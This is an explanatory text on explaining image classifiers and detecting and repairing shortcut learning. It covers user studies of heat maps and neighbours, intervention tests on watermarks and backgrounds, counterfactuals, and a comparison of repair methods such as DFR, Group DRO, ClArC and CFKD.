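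A hospital with labelled cases would probably make better use of them by resetting the thresholds. At Stanford, the convolutional network's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42.4% to 0.8% with the NIH threshold, although the network still ranked patients with the condition above those without it reasonably well. Confidence was also a more useful filter than enrichment. In Hanoi, keeping the more confident half of the convolutional network's flags reduced the share of wrong flags from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with higher enrichment reduced it to 50.3%.

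This is strong evidence against one automatic check, but enrichment is a crude summary because a map can lie entirely inside the chest and still highlight the wrong lung. Chapagai and colleagues didn't test other warning signs, such as disagreement between explanation methods, or explanation methods designed for transformers. Software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, so some of the "wrong" flags there were probably real findings. The study also had no human readers, who might notice things in a map that a single number leaves out.

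### Heat maps and neighbours in front of users

User studies address that last point, though mostly with images of animals and everyday objects. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen asked 320 people to accept or reject a classifier's labels for ImageNet photographs or for photographs of dogs from 120 breeds. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence. Some groups also saw a heat map, and one group saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class.

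| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation (a masking method) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On both sets of images, people did about as well with the map of the most prominent object as with Grad-CAM, even though a separate program made that map without access to the classifier. On ordinary photographs, a heat map often highlights the main object whether the label is correct or not, so it does little to help the user tell whether the label is wrong.

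Neighbours helped on ImageNet because people could compare them with the input. When the classifier called a bee-eater a lorikeet, the three lorikeets shown as neighbours had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. But when it confused a Bernese mountain dog with a Gordon setter, the neighbours looked almost the same as the input to anyone who didn't know the breeds, so they seemed to confirm the wrong label.

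How much an explanation helps therefore depends on what the user already knows. About half of ImageNet's classes are man-made things, many of them familiar, whereas few people can name 120 breeds of dog. Nguyen and colleagues asked people before each question whether they knew the class, and estimated that knowing it made a difference of 1 to 6 percentage points. They didn't test dog experts, who might well have benefited from the neighbours. In a follow-up on ImageNet with 11 machine learning researchers, those shown neighbours were right 76.7% of the time, against 68.0% for those shown Grad-CAM.

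### How the mix of test images changes the result

Every dog group scored lower than someone who rejected all the predictions would have. For each set of photographs, the researchers used 150 correct predictions, 150 natural mistakes and 150 mistakes they provoked by adding slight noise designed to mislead the classifier. Two thirds of the predictions were therefore wrong, so someone who rejected them all would have been right about 67% of the time.

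Let $q$ be the share of predictions that are right, $a$ the share of right predictions that a user accepts, and $b$ the share of wrong predictions that the user accepts. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = q\,a + (1-q)(1-b)$$

An explanation that makes people more trusting raises both $a$ and $b$, so it improves accuracy only if $q\,\Delta a > (1-q)\,\Delta b$. The table uses invented acceptance rates to show how much this matters.

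| | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Accuracy if a third are right | Accuracy if 80% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 80% | 50% | 60% | 74% |
| With explanation | 90% | 62% | 55% | 80% |

The same explanation is harmful in one test and helpful in the other, although it makes people worse at catching errors in both.

Something similar probably happened with the dogs. Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations generally made people accept more labels, except for the map of the most prominent object. They also calculated accuracy for natural images alone, weighting easy and hard cases by how often each occurs. By this measure, people shown neighbours were the most accurate on dog breeds, at 82.9%. A rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence scored 81.1%, and people with heat maps or confidence alone scored lower. On natural ImageNet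 photographs, the rule scored 80.8%, people with confidence alone 84.8%, and people with heat maps about 87% to 89%.

Readers of a user study therefore need $a$ and $b$ separately, and for a safety check $b$ is usually more important. Overall accuracy on a test with many errors is a poor guide to everyday use, and such tests are common. In the Kannada-digit study by Ford and Keane, for instance, half the predictions were wrong.

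### People believe explanations of wrong predictions

*HIVE* reports both rates. In its agreement task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and decided whether the prediction was correct. The photographs showed birds, and the researchers hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanation.

| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
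| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

BagNet classifies an image by adding up evidence from small patches, so its heat map is part of its calculation. People shown Grad-CAM heat maps believed wrong predictions almost as often as right ones. People shown ProtoPNet's prototypes were better at telling the two apart, but they still believed more than half of the wrong predictions.

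In a second task, people saw four possible predictions side by side, each with its own explanation. With Grad-CAM, they picked the correct one 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right and 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They could still identify the class the classifier had chosen in 53.6% of the cases where it was wrong. Grad-CAM gave people some idea of which class the classifier favoured, but this helped them find the correct class only when the classifier was right.

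Each of these studies had just 50 participants, who were not bird experts, and hiding the names made the task harder than real use. On ImageNet, however, showing the true class names didn't help and slightly lowered accuracy in most cases. People still valued the explanations enough that, on average, they would have switched to a classifier without them only if it were 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate, with the larger figure for high-risk uses.

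The usual automatic scores don't predict which maps help people. *HIVE* found almost no relationship between people's confidence in a prediction and how well its Grad-CAM map located the object. Nguyen and colleagues found that the strongest correlation between such a score and people's accuracy was 0.22. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reviews similar studies and points out that in image tasks people can compensate for a poor explanation with their own intuition. People may therefore answer correctly without any help from the explanation.

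### Comparing predictions instead of explaining one

Another option is to show people more predictions. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested this with 240 people in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, but asked them to find out which attributes a network used, not to accept or reject a label. The images showed two kinds of abstract animal, made of blocks, that differed in leg position. The researchers also linked body colour and block shape to the class. Participants judged whether each of five attributes mattered to the network, so guessing would score 50%.

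The simple baseline was a grid of 50 images sorted by class score. People who saw it were right 80.8% of the time. A second group saw counterfactuals, which are edited images that show what would change the prediction. The network had a special design that could turn its features $z$ back into an image, so the researchers could move the features along the class weights $w$ and display the result:

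$$\tilde z = z + \alpha w, \qquad \Delta s = \alpha\, w\cdot w$$

This group scored 84.5%, not significantly better than the grid. Counterfactuals did make the colour shortcut easier to find, with 82.3% correct answers against 59.2%. But they also changed the background very slightly, and some people concluded that the background mattered.

The third group saw automatically discovered concepts and scored 32.2%, worse than guessing. The concepts highlighted the whole animal, where colour, shape and posture overlap, but participants expected a relevant attribute to be highlighted on its own. The test was hard for concept methods because the network's features included negative values, which led the researchers to use a factorization that allows components to cancel, and because the components shown correlated only weakly with the class score. The poor result may therefore not apply to better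 components. Still, the strong result for the grid is a good reason to look at a classifier's other predictions before adding an explanation method.

### Interactive explanations

Letting users change an explanation could help them question it. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues gave 24 people interactive versions of heat maps, concept scores and prototypes for bird photographs. Participants could hide the less important parts with sliders, see labels by hovering the mouse, and change features such as wing colour with menus.

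Participants liked the labels best. Half found the menus overwhelming, partly because six menus with two options each allow 64 versions of one picture. In 61 of 72 trials, participants changed only one feature at a time and reset it before trying another. Still, six participants used the edits to correct a misunderstanding of the concept scores.

The explanations were mock-ups, and participants only had to name the most and least important parts of the bird. The study therefore doesn't show whether interaction helps people catch errors. Panigrahi and colleagues warn that it could make errors harder to catch, if people keep editing until the explanation agrees with what they already believe.

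*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. In its bird study, 342 people sorted photographs into two species of sparrow, each with one of four levels of help from a concept bottleneck model that used six concepts, such as "striped chest". In the most interactive version, people could switch a concept on or off and see whether the predicted species changed. Each person saw eight photographs that the model classified correctly and two that it got wrong.

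| Help from the model | Accuracy overall | Where the model was right | Where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Predicted species | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Species and concepts | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Species and editable concepts | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The three approximate figures follow from the other columns and could be off by four or five points because of rounding. The gain came from photographs that the model classified correctly. On photographs it misclassified, people with any kind of help appear to have done worse than people with none, though these differences weren't statistically significant. Someone who copied the model's answers would have scored 80%.

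Editing looks more promising. People changed 33% of the concepts that the model had detected wrongly and only 5% of those it had detected correctly, so they mostly used the feature as intended. The 56 people who edited at least one concept were right 86% of the time overall and 65% of the time on the model's mistakes. But these people chose to edit, so they may have been more careful to begin with. The researchers also picked photographs in which all six concepts were clearly visible, which won't always be true in practice. In a companion study with emails instead of images, editing didn't improve accuracy.

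### Whether recent studies change the picture

In *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025), people accepted or rejected computer-generated alignments of medical images. Their accuracy, weighted to reflect how often the AI would be right in practice, was 54.7% without help and 68.1% with an AI verdict and an explanation. But they often failed to overrule the AI when it was wrong, and the explanations increased their trust in it.

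*Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls an explanation misleading if a person found it helpful but then misjudged whether the prediction was correct. In a test of product inspection with 32 people, 3.1% of responses to the paper's concept-based method met this definition, the lowest rate of the three methods compared. Other studies could adopt this measure, which is valuable because ratings of helpfulness alone would count misleading explanations as successes.

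The clearest positive result comes from a different task, answering questions about documents. In *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026), people could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones using explanations that marked the part of the page containing the answer, because they could read that part and check. Someone using an image classifier can make a similar check if the explanation names a feature they can see in the photograph, such as a striped chest. A heat map over a lung doesn't name a feature to check, and a user who can't already recognise the disease has little basis for overruling the classifier.

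## Confirming a suspected shortcut and correcting it

An explanation can suggest that a classifier depends on a feature, but it doesn't prove it. A watermark can stand out on a relevance map even if it doesn't affect the network's output, and two images can match for a reason the viewer doesn't guess. An intervention tests the suspicion more directly by changing only the suspected feature in the image and running the classifier again.

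In the crow photograph, the suspected shortcut is the blue of the sky. Painting the sky grey sets "blue" to 0, which lowers the gull score from 3.2 to 0.2. The crow score stays at 1, so the prediction changes to "crow".

| Photograph | Body | Blue | Gull score | Crow score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crow against the sky | 0.1 | 0.75 | 3.2 | 1 | Gull |
| Same, sky painted grey | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | Crow |
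| Same, bird painted grey instead | 0 | 0.75 | 3.0 | 1 | Gull |
| Gull over the sea, sea painted grey | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 | Tie |

The third row is a control, which shows that paint alone doesn't flip the prediction. The last row shows that the network can't recognise a gull without blue, so a repair has to strengthen the body feature as well as remove the shortcut.

Grey paint removes the sky's texture along with its colour, so in a real network this edit wouldn't show which of the two mattered. Painting the sky other colours, or painting grass blue, would help separate their effects.

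### Adding or removing the feature

One flipped prediction could be due to chance, so the next step is to make the same edit to many images and count how many predictions change. Adding a cue is usually easier than removing one, because removal leaves a gap in the image that has to be filled.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, tested a suspected shortcut in this way. Many ImageNet training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the centre, and relevance maps of a ResNet-50 network highlighted it. The researchers then put a similar watermark on every validation image. Accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points, while accuracy over all classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The added watermark had different wording, so the presence of a watermark seems to matter more than its text.

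The rise is better evidence of the shortcut than the overall loss of accuracy. A watermark could lower accuracy just by covering part of the object, but covering part of a carton wouldn't make it easier to recognise. The average probability of "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so much of the overall loss probably came from something other than the shortcut.

It therefore helps to count switches *towards* the suspected class, as the spurious score does, and to repeat the test with an unrelated mark of the same size. The checker should also record the class scores, since painting one sky cell grey lowers the gull's score by a full point without changing the prediction.

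### Swapping backgrounds without fooling yourself

To test whether a network relies on the background, the checker can cut out the object and paste it onto another scene. But pasted pictures have hard edges and inconsistent lighting, and the network may misclassify them for those reasons rather than because of the new background.

When testing whether a classifier relies on the background, a good control is to paste the object onto a new background in both conditions. One ImageNet test set places each object on a background from its own class and then on a random one. Both versions look pasted, so the difference in accuracy between them mostly reflects the background. Li and colleagues measured a drop of about 5 points for ResNet-50. Comparing the random-background images with the original photographs would have mixed this effect with the damage done by pasting.

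The same idea works for other edits. If the checker erases a hospital tag with image-editing software, erasing an equally large area elsewhere shows how much the erasing itself changes the classifier's output. Where possible, the edit should also produce something that occurs in real images. An overcast sky is a better replacement for a blue one than a flat grey rectangle, and the checker can recolour a slide from one hospital to match the tint of slides from another.

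### Comparing images with and without the feature

To test for a shortcut without editing images, researchers can sort existing test images by class and by the suspected feature, then compare accuracy between the groups. The group accuracies also give a baseline for judging a repair.

Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures, to study two shortcuts at once. Each picture shows a city or country car with a background and a nearby object, such as a fire hydrant for the city or a cow for the country. The background and the object each match the car's class in 95% of training pictures. An ordinary network scored 97.6% on the usual mix. Its accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background didn't match, 11.2 points lower when only the object didn't, and 69.2 points lower when neither did.

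The last figure far exceeds the sum of the other two, 26.5. The classifier can evidently rely on either cue when the other is unavailable, so someone who tests the cues one at a time can badly underestimate the problem.

Groups of real images may also differ in unintended ways. For example, patients with a chest drain have already had treatment, so their lungs may look different too. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* adds that you can't tell from a group's low accuracy whether one cue, several cues or a lack of genuine evidence is responsible. Editing an image isolates the cause better, provided the edit looks natural.

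### The smallest change that flips the decision

All these tests require the checker to name a suspected shortcut first, but a counterfactual image does not. Software searches for a small change to the image that flips the prediction, and the checker looks at what changed. If the crow stays as it is, the gull score is 0.2 + 4 × "blue", which falls below 1 once "blue" is under 0.2. A good counterfactual would show the same crow under a sky that has lost about three quarters of its colour.

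A small change to an image can flip the classifier's decision without revealing anything about concepts, because it may consist of tiny, invisible changes to many pixels. *Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) lists six things a counterfactual should do: flip the prediction, look real, stay close to the original, change few features, allow varied alternatives and reflect what the classifier learned. These goals conflict. When the researchers rewarded their image generator simply for staying close to the original, it began to add invisible noise.

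A generator trained to produce realistic pictures avoids some of this, but its pictures may not follow the classifier's own decision boundary. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore start from the embedding $h$. With $w$ as the difference between the two classes' weights and $b$ as the difference between their constants, the nearest point where the scores are equal is

$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot h + b}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

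A step slightly beyond the decision boundary flips the prediction, and a trained generator turns the result into a picture. For the crow, the formula gives (−0.12, 0.31), but no photograph has a negative amount of "gull-like body". Even a point that is exactly right for the classifier may therefore have no matching image. The checker should at least run the generated picture through the classifier again and confirm that the visible change causes the flip.

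### What each repair needs

Once a test confirms the shortcut, the choice of repair depends largely on what the checker can supply.

| Repair | What it does | What the checker supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Deep feature reweighting (DFR) | Retrains the last layer on balanced data | Shortcut labels for a small set of images |
| Group DRO | Trains for the worst group | Shortcut labels for all training and validation images |
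| Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) | Penalises relevance in forbidden regions | A mask of the region in each image |
| P-ClArC | Removes a concept direction | A concept vector for the shortcut |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to that direction | The same vector |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) | Adds counterfactual images to the training data | An image generator and someone to judge its pictures |

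A shortcut label records whether an image contains the cue. The label and the class together determine the image's group, such as "gull without blue".

**Rebalancing.** DFR retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from every group, so the cue no longer predicts the class. In the toy network, this might change the gull weights from (2, 4) to (5, 0). The gull over the sea then scores 2.5 and the crow 0.5, and both predictions are right. This works only if the embedding still contains the real feature. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that early layers mostly encode the shortcut and late layers mostly lose the real feature, in proportions that vary with the data and the network. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* argues that rebalancing methods also add settings to tune and often require knowing exactly which shift to counteract.

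Group DRO keeps all the images but minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g} L(x_i,y_i,\theta)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of images in group $g$. A large network can satisfy this by memorising a small group, so the method also needs strong limits on the size of the weights.

**Penalising a region or a concept.** RRR adds a penalty when the gradient is large inside the forbidden region. This suits a shortcut such as a tag in a corner, but not a tint, which is not confined to one region. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues brightened the hand X-rays of one class and trained a network to estimate bone age. Its accuracy on brightened images was 49.8%, and RRR did not change it.

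P-ClArC works on the internal representation instead. Given a concept vector $v$ of length 1, it replaces the amount of the concept in each image with the average for images without it, $\bar h_{\text{clean}}$:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - v\,v^{\top}(h-\bar h_{\text{clean}})$$

With "blue" as the concept and grass pictures as the clean images, the crow scores 0.2 for "gull" and is classified correctly. The score for the gull over the sea drops to 1.0, which is the tie shown in the table above, so the later layers need retraining. P-ClArC also removes the concept for every class. Dreyer and colleagues found that when the shortcut was a timestamp, this lowered accuracy for classes that rely on similar features, such as "digital clock".

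RR-ClArC leaves the representation alone and adds a penalty to training:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,(\nabla_h s_c\cdot v)^2$$

The gull score has a derivative of 4 along "blue", so the penalty is 16λ. Halving the derivative cuts the penalty to 4λ. The checker can restrict the penalty to chosen classes. The penalty raised accuracy on the brightened X-rays to 77.7% without lowering it on normal ones.

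Both methods depend on the vector. Dreyer and colleagues compared vectors with the actual change inside the network when they added the cue. A vector computed by subtracting the average for images without the cue from the average for images with it had a cosine similarity above 0.9 to that change, while vectors from fitted separators had less than 0.6.

**Adding images.** CFKD generates a counterfactual for each image and asks a "teacher", ideally a human expert, whether the true class has changed. Suppose it fades the water in the picture of the gull over the sea, and the classifier now predicts "crow". The teacher sees that the bird is still a gull, so CFKD adds the altered picture to the training data with that label. This enlarges the rare group of gulls without blue, even if the group was empty at first.

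Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, tested whether the teacher matters by using one that answered at random. The classifier then did no better than guessing. The choice of generator also mattered. On the hospital slides, accuracy averaged over the groups rose to 78.7% with their preferred generator, but with three others it was between 48.4% and 55.3%, no better than before the repair. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) also trains on counterfactual images, but builds them by finding compact regions that change the decision.

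### The April 2026 comparison

In an April 2026 reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender compared five of these repairs, all except RRR. They wanted conditions like those in medicine, where data are scarce and the rare groups are tiny.

The experiments used five image collections. In Squares, the task was to judge the brightness of a small square, and the shortcut was the brightness of the background. One collection of celebrity faces paired smiling with the opacity of a watermark, and another paired blond hair with gender. The shortcut was tint in the hospital slides and size in the ovarian follicles. Each collection except the follicles came in two versions. In the symmetric version, the shortcut agreed with the class in 98% of images. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly and only the other was skewed. Each version had 800 training and 200 validation images, so a rare combination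 of class and shortcut had 8 images for training and 2 for validation.

The table gives test accuracy averaged over the four groups, using the true shortcut labels where a method needs them.

| Collection | Before | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
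| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Slides, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Slides, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
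| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |

CFKD came first in six of the nine rows. It failed on the asymmetric slides, where worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers couldn't find out why; judging whether a generated slide looks right requires a pathologist.

The comparison favours CFKD and handicaps DFR. CFKD's teacher was a network trained on balanced data rather than a person, so it added information that the other methods didn't have. DFR works best with images kept out of the original training. Here it had to reuse 32 training images, and the network had already memorised most of them, so there was almost no error left to learn from. On the follicles, where it had 372 images, DFR came second.

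Bender helped develop CFKD, and both of the study's authors co-wrote the 2025 paper on it. The five CFKD scores in that paper reappear unchanged in the study, so they aren't independent confirmation. DFR's scores on the same collections differed by up to 9 points between the two papers, which gives some idea of how unstable such results are. The ranking is plausible, but a test by people with no stake in any of the methods would be stronger evidence.

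### When nobody has labelled the shortcut

True labels are often unavailable in practice, so Delzer and Bender repeated the experiment with labels from SpRAy, which groups images by their relevance maps. SpRAy produced usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. On those five, DFR, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC lost between 3 and 4 points on average after the switch and Group DRO lost less than 1, while CFKD does not need such labels.

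SpRAy worked well on Squares, but on other datasets it often grouped images by a feature other than the shortcut. It grouped some slides by a black bar and faces by background colour. For one rare group among the smiling faces, only 20% of the images it selected belonged to that group. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers drew the groups by hand on a plot, already knowing which shortcut to look for. Someone without that knowledge would probably do worse.

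They consider SpRAy the only broadly suitable tool for this task. That may be too strong, since they tested neither GEORGE nor ExMap, which *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) lists as methods that need no group labels.

### Choosing among repaired networks

Most of these repairs have settings to choose, such as the layer or the strength of the penalty. People usually try many settings and keep the network that does best on the validation images. When a rare group has only two validation images, this choice is close to random.

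Suppose each repaired network is right on only 30% of a rare group. It gets both validation images right with probability 0.3² = 0.09. Among 20 such networks with independent errors, the chance that at least one looks perfect is

$$1-(1-0.09)^{20}\approx 0.85$$

Real networks make related errors, so the figure is only a guide, but the study found the same problem. On the asymmetric blond-hair data, P-ClArC did best in validation when applied at the first layer, but best on the test images when applied at the sixth. With RR-ClArC and SpRAy labels on the smiling faces, the chosen network scored 57.0%, although another of the top 20 would have come close to the 68.7% reached with true labels. Methods with few settings, such as Group DRO, suffered less because they produced fewer networks to choose from, so there was less chance of picking one that had scored well in validation by luck.

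CFKD avoids group labels here too. It uses the share of counterfactuals in which the teacher agrees that the class has changed, which is a sensible measure if the teacher is good. For the other methods, a few dozen more labelled images from the rare groups would probably help more than a longer search over settings.

The gain from correcting a shortcut also depends on how strong the shortcut is. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) reports no substantial benefit on altered handwritten digits until the cue accompanied the class in more than 85% of cases. At 95%, most methods improved the AUC by about 5 to 10 points on test images where the link between cue and class was reversed.

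### Checking that the shortcut hasn't moved

A network that stops using one shortcut may rely more on another. Li and colleagues trained a network on UrbanCars with Group DRO, using labels for one cue, and measured its reliance on both cues. The table shows how far accuracy fell when each cue was unusual.

| Training | Unusual background | Unusual object |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 points | 11.2 points |
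| Group DRO with background labels | 4.2 points | 26.9 points |
| Group DRO with object labels | 31.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Group DRO with both | 10.9 points | 3.6 points |

Someone who measured only the labelled cue would have judged either of the middle two repairs a success. Similarly, on ImageNet, training with altered backgrounds slightly reduced reliance on the background but increased the effect of the carton watermark. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) notes that labelled attributes may not include the shortcuts a particular network uses.

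Li and colleagues had more success when they trained several last layers, each on images with one kind of edit, and used another classifier to set each layer's weight. The two gaps shrank to 2.1 and 2.7 points, and the gap when both cues were unusual fell from 69.2 to 5.9 points. But the method works only for shortcuts that have already been identified.

After a repair, the checker should therefore repeat the whole search, not just the test that the network failed. The checker should measure the gap for every known cue, alone and in combination, and generate new explanations to check for new cues. Counterfactuals are useful for this. When Bender and colleagues generated them before and after CFKD, the edits moved from the background to the square, from the watermark to the mouth, and from the size of the follicle to its inner cells.

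A TCAV score is weaker evidence that a repair worked, because it ignores the size of an effect. Dreyer and colleagues treat a score near 0.5 as a sign that a cue no longer pushes predictions in one direction. But the toy network's score would stay at 1.0 even if a repair cut its weight on "blue" from 4 to 0.1.

The strongest check uses images from another hospital, camera or region, where the old links between cues and classes are less likely to hold. The checker should set these images aside before trying any repairs, because when a network is chosen for its score on a set of images, part of that score may be due to luck.
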